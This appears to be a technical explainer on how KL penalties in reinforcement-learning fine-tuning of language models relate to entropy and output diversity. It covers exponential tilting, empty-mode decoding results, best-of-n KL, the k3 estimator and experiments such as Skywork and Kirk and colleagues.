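The entropy of a long response can be much larger than the surprisal of the most likely response, and random sampling almost never reveals this. In the earlier example of 100 independent tokens, a sampled response usually has about 70 of the likelier token and 30 of the other, so its surprisal is about 61 nats. The standard deviation is 3.9 nats, so nearly all samples fall between 53 and 69 nats. The most likely response has a surprisal of 36 nats, far below that range.

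The mode is about 110 billion times as probable as any one response with a 70–30 split, but there are about 3 × 10^25 such responses and only one mode. Sampling from the reference would produce the mode about once in 3 × 10^15 attempts. Information theorists call a response *typical* if its surprisal is close to the entropy. For long sequences of this kind, typical responses have nearly all the probability.

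Aboulalaâ makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most likely sequence, but a long run of tosses will almost certainly contain some tails. He adds that the most probable text would also be poor, because text that is predictable at every step carries almost no information and often becomes repetitive.

When the opening token determines how much the rest varies, the most likely response can be far more probable than a typical one. Suppose the branching factor of 1.2 after the rare opening comes from choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.955 and 0.045. The most likely response begins with the rare opening and then takes the favoured token 200 times. Its surprisal is 13.1 nats, with 3.9 from the opening and 9.2 from the other tokens, while a typical response has 277. It is therefore more than 10^100 times as probable as any single typical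 response. Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, would still miss it if any other first token had a probability above 0.02.

### When the most probable translation is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a similar gap in real machine translation models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, they devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one it has found. They ran the search with an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences.

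The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. For a larger and stronger model, the figure was 25.8%. The usual approximate search, which keeps ten candidates at a time, never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable one.

Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a serious fault in the models, but in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) disagreed. They sampled translations from the models instead of searching for the most probable one. The samples were rarely empty, and their lengths and word patterns matched human translations reasonably well. For held-out sentences from the training data, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered, on average, only 16% to 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. Eikema and Aziz argue that when the probability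 is spread this thinly, the most likely translation is close to arbitrary and is weak evidence about the model.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes part of the problem to *label smoothing*, a training technique that deliberately makes a model less confident. It lowers the probability of each correct token by about 0.05. A fall from 0.60 to 0.55 adds 0.09 nats of surprisal per token, which comes to 3.5 nats over 40 tokens, while an empty translation has no words over which the increase can add up.

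Later work supports the finding and extends it beyond translation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact searches on several models in *MAP's not dead yet*.

| Model | Share of prompts with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, a base model | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, LLaMA fine-tuned for chat | 7.7% |

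Fine-tuning on full answers made empty modes much rarer but didn't remove the wider problem. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most likely response was a placeholder that means "no output". The prompts with empty modes were generally open-ended, while those where the base LLaMA's mode was a real answer were mostly factual questions. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for much larger models.

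Yoshida and colleagues' explanation doesn't require any fault in the model. Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally common in the training data, and a fraction ε of the data consists of 10 bad outputs. A bad output becomes the mode only if ε is above one third. But if there are 2^100 good outputs, as there might be for a scientific abstract, an ε of 10^−29 is enough. A perfectly trained model would match these frequencies, and its samples would still almost always be good.

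The canned-answer example works the same way, and the translation models give a realistic probability for it. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the average log-probability of an empty output in the Chinese–English model corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A policy that always returned an empty output would therefore have an average KL of about 9.2 nats, which is within Ziegler and colleagues' 10-nat target. A sensible reward would keep a policy from returning empty outputs, but perhaps not from giving a stock reply that is just as probable.

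When a model collapses to the empty output, it loses more entropy on longer source sentences, but the KL is almost the same. The probability of an empty output falls only to about 9 in 100,000 for longer sentences, which raises the KL of total collapse by 0.1 nats, while the number of good translations grows and the model's entropy grows with it. If tokens were independent, the mode's surprisal would rise in proportion to the length, and the min-entropy bound would guarantee more entropy for longer responses. When the mode is an empty output, the bound stays at about 9 nats minus the KL budget, however long a normal response would be.

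### What average KL per token hides

Training charts often show KL per token, the total divided by the number of tokens. For the policy that always chooses the rare opening, this is 3.9 nats over 201 tokens, or about 0.02. That average looks like a tiny change at every step, although the policy changed a lot at the opening and not at all afterward.

A policy that changes slightly at every step can have the same average KL. Suppose it keeps the reference's choice of opening but slightly favours some of the four options in ordinary text, so that each choice has 0.02 nats less entropy. Since the reference chooses evenly among those options, the KL at each of those tokens is also 0.02 nats. The total KL is again 3.9 nats, but this policy keeps about 269 nats of entropy, compared with 36 for the other policy.

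Dividing by length also makes longer responses look closer to the reference. If both the formulaic and the ordinary text ran to 1,000 tokens instead of 200, the average KL would drop to 0.004 nats per token, even though the total KL would be the same and the policy would have lost five times as much entropy. A falling KL per token may therefore only mean that responses are getting longer.

Plotting the average KL at each token position, as *SAVeR²* does, would distinguish the two policies. One would show a spike of 3.9 at the first token, and the other a low, flat line. When responses vary in length, the average at each position covers only the responses that reach it. The total KL is therefore the sum of these averages, each weighted by the share of responses that reach that position.

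Even this plot shows only where the KL arises. A spike at the first token looks the same whether a formulaic reply or 200 high-entropy tokens follow. To distinguish these cases, the developer also needs the policy's entropy at each position, measured on responses sampled from the policy.

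## Does a KL penalty in the training objective prevent the collapse?

The bounds so far concern what a policy could do within a given KL, but exactly one policy maximises a penalised objective. That policy has a simple formula, and whether it keeps the reference's variety depends largely on the size of the reward differences relative to β.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, multiply the reference's probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale:

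π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference's log-probabilities cancel and

average reward − β KL(π‖q) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control as statistical inference. Statisticians call π* an *exponential tilt* of q.

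Suppose a rater scores the cat name Pebble at 1.0 and the other three names at 0.8. The reference gives Pebble a probability of 0.125 and has an entropy of 1.21 nats.

| β | Probability of Pebble under π* | KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999999 | 2.08 | 0.00 |

With β = 0.1 the best policy is about as varied as the reference, but with β = 0.01 it virtually always outputs Pebble, even though the rater liked the other names nearly as much.

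The policies on the entropy frontier are also exponential tilts. If the reward of each response were its log-probability under the reference, π* would be the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, which has the lowest possible entropy for its KL. A reward that favours responses already likely under the reference is therefore the kind that lowers entropy most for a given KL.

### Why the penalty might protect diversity

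Without the penalty, the objective favours putting all probability on the best response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. They interpret the formula for π*, the optimal policy with the penalty, as Bayes' rule, where the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence about which responses are good, and π* is the posterior. Penalised training then approximates a whole distribution instead of searching for a single best response, which they say explains how it can keep the original model's fluency and diversity.

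In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyze training on a planning task reduced to finding a path through a graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Several next steps can be equally valid. They prove that without a penalty, once the model has ruled out the invalid steps, each update on average moves its distribution over the valid ones further from uniform or leaves the distance unchanged. Training reinforces whichever valid step the model happens to sample, so the model samples it more often, and nothing in the objective counteracts this.

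The KL penalty pulls the trained model toward the base model. With a penalty of weight λ, training can converge only where each step's probability is either zero or proportional to the base model's probability times exp(v/λ), where v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. In tests with a one-layer transformer, the unpenalised model ended up producing a single path for each pair of endpoints. The penalised models still produced many, but their training accuracy stayed below 100%.

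Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable. If the base model gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty discourages training from either eliminating that step or making it common.

Total collapse onto a single response a is also never optimal if β is positive and the reference gives some other response b nonzero probability. Moving a small probability ε from a to b lowers the average reward by at most ε times the reward gap between them, and lowers the KL by roughly ε log(1/ε). Because log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the KL reduction, weighted by β, exceeds the lost reward when ε is small enough, so the objective improves.

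### How much probability the optimum leaves

The penalty keeps every response possible, as Juneja and colleagues showed, but a response's probability can still be far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how small it can get by comparing two responses under π*. The constant Z cancels, leaving

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(q(a)/q(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

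If the reference finds the two responses equally likely, only the reward term remains. A linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. For a gap of 0.1:

| β | How many times likelier the better response becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used KL coefficient. At that setting the gap comes to 100 nats, so the factor is e^100. A billion samples a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have included the worse response. The proof that total collapse is never optimal still holds, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero.

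The Bayesian reading has the same limitation. A posterior is only as spread out as the evidence allows, and β determines how strongly each difference in reward counts as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten changes π* in the same way as dividing β by ten.

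When the reward and the reference disagree about which response is better, the formula gives the β at which the preference flips. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives

β = (r(b) − r(a)) / (log q(a) − log q(b))

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' toy problems, the response that is more likely under the reference has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy makes the two equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the first response is 1.3 times as likely as the second. At 0.10, the second is 1.8 times as likely as the first, and at 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. Raising β again would give both responses substantial probability, but it would also return probability to poor responses that are likely under the reference.

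The same calculation works for groups of responses, such as those that share a strategy. With a KL penalty, a strategy's reward must exceed that of the others by 9.2β to raise its probability from 1% under the reference to 99% under π*. That is 0.92 at β = 0.1, nearly the whole range of a pass-or-fail reward, but only 0.009 at β = 0.001. Huang and colleagues' result that a large enough reward gap outweighs a fixed KL penalty also covers a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

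A learned reward model will rarely score two equally good essays within 0.009 of each other. With a small β, the optimal policy would then concentrate on whichever essay happened to score higher.

### Is reverse KL to blame for seeking one mode?

People often attribute lost diversity to reverse KL being "mode-seeking", whereas forward KL is "mass-covering". The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target distribution with two separate humps. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, because reverse KL heavily penalises placing probability between the humps, where the target has little. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both.

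GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this describes a model too restricted to match its target. When they replaced the bell curve with a distribution that could set each outcome's probability separately, minimizing either direction of KL recovered both humps.

Penalised training involves two reverse KLs. The penalty uses KL(π‖q), the distance to the reference, and by the identity above, maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). If the policy is flexible enough and the minimisation is complete, the policy ends at π* and has as many humps as π*. With β = 0.132 in the toy problem, both good responses would be equally likely, even though training minimises a reverse KL. If π* has only one hump, that is due to the combination of reward, reference and β.

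This argument assumes that a language model can match π*. Korbak and colleagues warn that a given model may be unable to represent this target. In that case, the mode-seeking account could apply, and mode-seeking would add to any concentration already in the target.

For a forward KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum as β q(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Probability falls much more slowly as reward drops than under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, a response whose reward is 0.1 below the best can fall to about 1% of its reference probability but no lower, while under reverse KL it can fall to a fraction e^−100. Even so, GX-Chen and colleagues find that either penalty can concentrate the optimum on one mode.

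### What a collapse costs in reward

We can also price a collapse directly. A policy that stays at the reference earns the reference's average reward and pays no penalty. A policy that always gives the response y earns r(y) and pays β log(1/q(y)). Collapsing onto y is therefore better than staying put whenever

r(y) − (average reward under q) > β log(1/q(y))

Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time and gives one particular correct solution with probability 1 in 22,000. A policy that always gives that solution has a reverse KL of about 10 nats from the reference. Its expected reward is 0.5 higher, and at β = 0.001 the KL penalty is 0.01. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 1.0, which is more than the gain in reward.

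The penalty grows with surprisal, so it is not always negligible when β is small. Always repeating one 1,000-token response with a surprisal of 300 nats incurs a penalty of 0.3 even at β = 0.001. This gives some protection against memorising a particular long text word for word, but much less against always using the same opening or method, which may add only a few nats to the KL.

Beating the reference doesn't make a collapsed policy optimal. The identity for the objective shows how far it falls short of the best policy:

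shortfall = β log(1/π*(y))

If π* gives y a probability of 0.05, total collapse onto y loses 3β, or 0.003 of reward at β = 0.001. The same rule holds for collapse onto a set. A policy that drops half of the optimum's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest loses β log 2, or 0.0007 at the same β. For comparison, the average of 1,000 pass-or-fail rewards has a standard error of about 0.016 when the success rate is 50%.

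Even when the best policy, π*, is diverse, a far less diverse one can score almost as well. A training run may therefore nearly maximize the objective while the policy's entropy is still far below that of π*.

### When every response is simply right or wrong

Reasoning models often train on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let C be the set of correct responses and c the total probability the reference gives them. The formula for π* then multiplies every correct response by the same factor, and the total probability of a correct response becomes

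π*(C) = c e^(1/β) / (c e^(1/β) + 1 − c)

If the reference is right 1% of the time, the optimal policy is right 60% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. As β shrinks further, the policy approaches the reference restricted to C. By the rule for restricted sets, its KL from the reference approaches log(1/c), which is 4.6 nats here and 0.69 nats for a problem the reference solves half the time. Korbak and colleagues propose the same kind of target for a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise speak as before.

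For any positive β, the optimal policy gives the correct responses in exactly the same proportions to one another as the reference does. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified problem with several equally good choices and one bad one, and GX-Chen and colleagues treat that result as a special case of theirs. Without a penalty, all policies that are always correct would be equally good, including one that always gives the same answer, but even a tiny penalty favours the one that keeps the reference's proportions.

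The drawback, which GX-Chen and colleagues stress, is that a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one, even when β is lowered. They count equal rewards among the settings that tend to produce a single mode. That is true when the reference already strongly favours one correct answer, but the objective then only preserves the reference's imbalance.

A rare correct response still becomes more likely. Suppose the reference uses one correct method 9.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. As β shrinks, these rates approach 99% and 1%, and the chance of seeing the rarer method at least once in 100 samples rises from 10% to 63%. At the exact optimum, every correct response is at least as likely as it was under the reference, so pass@k cannot fall for any k.

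Total entropy can still fall sharply. In the previous section's example where a rare opening leads to formulaic text, a checker that accepted only the formulaic replies would lower the optimum's entropy from 273 nats to about 36, at a KL of 3.9. All of that loss comes from discarding responses the checker rejects, and the entropy among accepted responses doesn't change.

If a model trained this way loses variety among its correct answers, the exact optimum for a right-or-wrong reward can't be the reason. The reward may not have been purely right or wrong. A length penalty or a small formatting bonus gives correct responses different rewards, and at β = 0.001 a difference of 0.01 multiplies their relative probability by 22,000.

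Finite sampling may also contribute to the collapse. The planning study describes drift among equally rewarded steps, which a KL penalty with a small β only weakly opposes. Rare responses are also missing from most groups of samples, so training seldom reinforces them directly.

The optimiser can also miss the optimum for other reasons, such as stopping early or sharing parameters across prompts. Training seems to have missed it in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, who asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave the same reward for either. Across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary penalised runs collapsed to a single answer, usually but not always the 1 that the base model preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's odds. A run that ended on 2 had moved against those odds, so the formula for π* can't explain it.

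When rewards are graded, it is harder to tell whether a collapse comes from the optimum or from the training process. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to design protein sequences, scoring each one on its predicted structure and stability. The models converged on a narrow set of high-scoring sequences, and the paper added a diversity term alongside the KL penalty. Continuous scores rarely tie, so the optimum π* may itself have been narrow, and sampling drift could have narrowed the models further.

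### The KL of picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling changes a model's output distribution without any training, and its KL from the reference is easy to calculate. Rank the possible responses by reward, and let u be the share of the reference's probability on responses that score lower than a given one. If there are no ties and no single response has much probability, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a response drawn from the reference. For the best of n draws, its density is n u^(n−1), so the log-ratio between the two distributions is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u over the chosen responses is −1/n, which gives

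KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper bound when responses tie or have substantial probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives both this bound and the corresponding one for forward KL, n − 1 − log n.

| n | Reverse KL | Forward KL | How much rarer a response of median reward becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 2 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 2,000 times |
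| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 10^17 times |

Choosing the best of n samples increases reverse KL only with the logarithm of n, while the factor by which low-ranked samples become less likely grows exponentially with n. Ziegler and colleagues set a 10-nat target for positive story continuations. Reaching it this way would require choosing the best of about 60,000 samples, so the target allowed a great deal of selection.

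*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also compares best-of-n with the tilted policy whose KL budget is log n. Best-of-n stays within that budget, so its average reward can't be higher than the tilted policy's. The tilted policy responds to the size of reward differences, but best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 1. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, whereas a tilt with a small β has no such fixed limit.

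The formula can overstate the KL considerably. The canned-answer reference has a 5% chance of giving an apology. If the reward model scores the apology highest and all the poems equally, the KL of best-of-n levels off at log 20, or 3.0 nats, as n grows. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps rising. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows the same levelling off in small examples and proposes an estimator that never exceeds the formula.

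In this example, the best of 64 samples is an apology 96% of the time. The KL from the reference is 2.7 nats, and the entropy falls from 87.7 nats to 3.6. If the reference never apologised and every poem had a different score, the KL would be slightly higher, at 3.2 nats, but the entropy would fall only from 92 nats to 89.

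## What do experiments that track KL and diversity find?

Researchers have repeatedly found that models lose variety during training with a KL penalty, but their results conflict on whether a larger penalty helps. Much of this evidence concerns the penalty coefficient β rather than the KL that a run reached. How researchers estimate KL, entropy and diversity also affects what each experiment can show.

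### Estimating KL from the policy's samples

The simplest estimate of KL averages the log-ratio log(π/q) over the policy's own samples. The GRPO algorithm normally uses an alternative called *k3*. For each sampled token, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* writes it as

q/π − log(q/π) − 1

where both probabilities are conditioned on the same prefix. This is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1. Its average is also correct, because q/π averages to one over the policy's samples as long as the policy gives some probability to everything the reference can produce.

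In the cat-name example, k3 can underestimate the KL when a batch contains no rare names. For the policy that outputs Smoky 97% of the time, k3 is 0.18 for Smoky, 20.8 for Misty and 9.0 for each of the other two names. The weighted average is 0.56 nats, the true KL, but more than two thirds of it comes from the three names that together make up only 3% of the policy's outputs. In a batch of 16 samples, there is a 61% chance that every name is Smoky, in which case the log-ratio estimate is 0.66 nats and the k3 estimate is 0.18.

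With a fully collapsed policy, k3 is wrong however many samples we draw. For example, if the policy always gives the canned apology, which has a reference probability of 0.05, the log-ratio correctly gives 3.00 nats, while k3 gives 2.05. The missing 0.95 is the reference probability of all the poems that the policy never writes. A real policy would still write a poem very occasionally, and the enormous k3 values of those rare samples would raise the average to the correct value. But a training batch would almost never include one.

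The choice of estimator matters more when it is part of the training loss. With the sampled tokens held fixed, the gradient of k3 is

(1 − q/π) ∇log π

The 1 contributes nothing when averaged over tokens drawn from the policy, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The remaining term, −Σ q ∇log π, is the gradient of the *forward* KL between the two next-token distributions. So although the value of the k3 loss estimates reverse KL, following its gradient reduces forward KL at the prefixes the policy generates. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, does penalise reverse KL. Forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the models are close, but a run with a k3 loss isn't a clean test of reverse KL once the models are far apart.

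### Averages over tokens and totals over responses

Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, and each has a log-ratio of 5 nats. The average per response is 5 nats. If we divide each log-ratio by the length of its response and average the two results, we get 0.028 nats per token. If we divide the sum of the log-ratios by the total number of tokens, we get 0.010.

Papers use all three conventions. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats are totals per response. The standard GRPO loss divides by each response's length, and the Skywork team's version divides by the number of tokens in the batch. A published KL of 0.01 is hard to interpret without the averaging rule and the typical response length.

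Entropy has the same problem, because training charts usually show it per token. The first stage of training for one Skywork model cut its average response length on a set of competition problems from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. If entropy had stayed at 0.2 nats per token, the chart would have been flat while the entropy of the whole response fell from about 2,500 nats to 1,080.

(Much of that loss may be harmless, since a shorter solution has fewer places to vary its wording.)

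Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. Skywork runs that sampled at a temperature of 0.6 started with lower entropy than runs at 1.0. To measure KL correctly, a developer has to compute both models' log-probabilities for the distributions being compared. If the responses come from a sharpened policy but the log-probabilities come from the unsharpened one, the average log-ratio isn't the KL of either policy from the reference.

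### Three numbers that reveal the cancellation

To tell whether falling surprisal is hiding a loss of entropy, a developer needs the policy's entropy H(π), the cross-entropy CE(π,q) and the reference's entropy H(q), all measured on the same prompts as totals per response.

The policy that always apologises has a cross-entropy of 3.0 nats, far below the reference's entropy H(q) of 87.7 nats, so the policy has moved to responses that have unusually high probability under the reference. If the cross-entropy had stayed near H(q), the KL would be close to the entropy loss.

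The first two numbers take little extra computation when the KL is already being computed, but H(q) requires samples from the reference. Training often starts with a policy identical to the reference, so the entropy at step zero is H(q) for the prompts in that batch. A developer can compute it once on a fixed set of prompts and compare later policies on the same set. The starting entropy is no longer H(q) if a later stage starts from a trained checkpoint but keeps the original model as the reference.

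An entropy loss of tens of nats would be easy to detect despite sampling error. The standard error of an entropy estimate is the standard deviation of surprisal divided by the square root of the number of samples. For the canned-answer reference, the standard deviation is 19 nats, so 1,000 samples give a standard error of 0.6 nats.

### Many wordings of one opinion

Entropy, even measured perfectly, doesn't show whether responses differ in meaning. For example, a policy could answer every question about income inequality by recommending a higher minimum wage. If it used a billion different wordings equally often, it would have at least 20 nats of entropy even though every response gave the same opinion.

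Researchers therefore measure the diversity of the text itself, using measures that can disagree. Counting distinct *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) measures variety of wording. Comparing *embeddings* (numerical representations that a separate model assigns to sentences) is closer to measuring variety of meaning.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai et al., 2025) tested a method that rewards a model for varied summaries. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised the share of distinct n-grams from 0.118 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.145. But the average similarity between embeddings also rose, from 0.760 to 0.775. The summaries used more varied wording but were slightly more alike in meaning, at least according to the embedding model.

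### A larger penalty with less diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on a Reddit summarisation task. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human-written summaries, then trained it with PPO against a learned reward model, using β = 0.05 and the fine-tuned model as the reference.

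For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1. They measured how varied each set was by the number of distinct n-grams (corrected for length), the dissimilarity of sentence embeddings, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted rather than implied each other.

Reinforcement learning made the summaries of a single post much less varied on the first two measures, but made no meaningful difference on the logical measure. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each of the 500, and found a much smaller loss of diversity. Reinforcement learning had therefore mainly narrowed the range of answers the models gave to the same prompt.

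They also measured best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model. On the first two measures, its outputs for different posts were at least as varied as the fine-tuned model's, so the reward model alone can't explain why summaries of different posts became more alike. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats from the distribution it samples from, but PPO has no such fixed limit.

In initial tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their measures, designed for short outputs, don't work well on long ones.

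Kirk and colleagues tried several values of the KL penalty coefficient β on the summarisation task. Higher values produced less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty protected diversity. They concluded that changing β didn't provide a way to trade quality for diversity.

This result gives some reason to doubt that the penalty works as an entropy bonus, but it has limits. The sweep compares runs by their coefficient β, not by the KL they reached, so we can't tell how much closer to the reference a higher β kept the model. The error bars on diversity for single posts show variation between prompts, not between repeated training runs, so one bad run could have had a large effect on the trend.

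### A strong penalty that kept outputs apart

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reported much more favourable results in the same year. It replaced PPO with a simpler loop in which the language model generates a batch of answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer as a supervised example. A KL term in the loss pulls the model back towards its starting point.

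The experiment used LLaMA-7B and a mixture of questions, including ordinary web queries and attempts to provoke harmful answers. With a KL coefficient of zero, the model reached the highest reward, but its outputs became very similar to one another. Common symptoms across the paper's experiments included apologies attached to refusals, claims to work on a technology company's support team, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of answers. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the outputs were about as similar to one another as the original model's.

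Mukobi and colleagues also swept the coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds. A wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and low similarity when they started from a model already trained to follow instructions than when they started from the base model.

However, their loss penalizes the forward KL rather than the reverse KL. The penalty is β × KL(p₀‖p_θ), where p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the one in training, and it would become very large if the trained model dropped a response that the original model often gives. The experiment is good evidence that a strong pull towards the original model can prevent collapse, but not that a reverse KL penalty would have done the same.

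The similarity measure also largely misses losses of diversity among answers to a single prompt, which is where Kirk and colleagues found the largest losses. It compares pairs of answers from the same dataset with METEOR, a score normally used to compare a machine translation with a human one. These pairs generally answer different questions. A low score therefore shows that the model isn't repeating one text whatever the prompt, but a model with exactly one answer to each question could also score low.

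### A larger penalty with more diversity

Sun and colleagues also used Reddit summaries, with newer models. They drew ten summaries for each of 2,000 posts. The table gives the share of distinct n-grams among all n-grams in each set of ten, averaged over posts, and the reward.

| Model | Distinct n-grams before RL | After RL | After RL with curiosity | Reward after RL | Reward with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
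| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty cut the share of distinct n-grams by a third to two thirds. The embeddings of the summaries also became more similar in all four models. For Gemma-2B, diversity fell mostly early in training and then stayed low.

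The reward gains help explain why the penalty didn't prevent this. For Gemma-2B, the average reward rose by 1.42. At β = 0.05, a gain of that size outweighs the penalty for any KL below 28 nats. That is a very large KL, and the policy's actual KL may have been much lower.

Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with β = 0.05 and β = 0.075. The larger β gave higher diversity and lower reward. Kirk and colleagues looked for this trade-off and didn't find it. Two values of β on one small model can't establish how general the trade-off is, but the result shows that the pattern in the earlier sweep isn't universal.

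The "curiosity" columns in the table show results for the paper's own method. A small network learns to predict the language model's internal representation of the text after each new token. The policy gets extra reward when the prediction is poor, but only if the sampled token wasn't the policy's most likely one. As the network learns, the policy stops getting this bonus for familiar choices.

With this extra reward, diversity was higher at both values of β, without a loss of reward. So changing the reward can change the policy's diversity a good deal at a fixed KL coefficient. The curiosity-trained models' summaries still had fewer distinct n-grams than those of the models before reinforcement learning.

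### What happened when Skywork measured the KL

The Skywork team reports the KL during training, which the comparisons of β above don't include. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, on mathematics and coding problems. In the first stage they used a k3 loss with β = 0.001. They then continued training from the resulting checkpoint twice, once with the same β and once with β = 0.

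With the penalty on, the measured KL fell rapidly towards zero, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, did not improve significantly. The team concluded that the penalty was pulling the policy back to the reference and undoing its progress, and they trained their released models without it.

A coefficient of 0.001 can do this because these responses can be very long. Each nat of KL lowers the reward by only 0.001, but a KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 10,000 tokens, which makes the penalty 0.2. Always choosing an opening to which the reference gives a probability of 0.02 adds a penalty of only 0.004. A small coefficient can therefore substantially restrain slight changes throughout a long response while barely restraining one decisive change at the start.

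We can't tell from this experiment whether the penalty prevents entropy collapse, because both runs also used a separate control to keep entropy up. The program compared the entropy per token with a target of 0.2 nats at every step. If entropy was below the target, it turned on an entropy bonus and raised its weight by 0.005. This control would have made any effect of the KL penalty on entropy hard to see.

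### Why entropy falls in runs without a penalty

The team's main experiments on entropy collapse used no KL penalty. They show how much entropy can depend on the training procedure when the objective stays the same.

The baseline updated the model once per batch of samples. Its entropy declined gradually, and its AIME 2024 score reached 69.2% after 2,700 steps. Making two or four updates per batch, either by splitting the batch or by reusing it, drove entropy to very low values within a few training steps. Test scores then no longer improved consistently and ended up below the baseline's. With four updates, quadrupling the number of prompts per batch didn't prevent the collapse.

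When one batch is used for several updates, the later updates use samples from a slightly older version of the policy. The team tested whether these outdated samples or the smaller amount of data per update caused the premature collapse. When they ran the smaller batches with a single update each, the collapse disappeared, so they suspect the outdated samples.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* looks at a single update and asks how much it changes the entropy of the next-token distribution. The analysis assumes that the model can adjust its probabilities in each context independently. With fresh samples and no clipping of large updates, the change in entropy is approximately proportional to

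−average of A × (1 − π) × (log π + H)

Here π is the probability of the sampled token and H is the entropy in that context. A is the *advantage*, which is positive for responses that scored better than the others in their group. The last factor is positive for tokens common in their context (π > e^(−H)) and negative for rare ones.

Entropy therefore falls when training reinforces a common token in a correct answer or discourages a rare token in a wrong one. It rises when training reinforces a rare token in a correct answer or discourages a common token in a wrong one. When the paper tested this, training on correct answers alone made entropy collapse quickly, while training on wrong answers alone kept it high.

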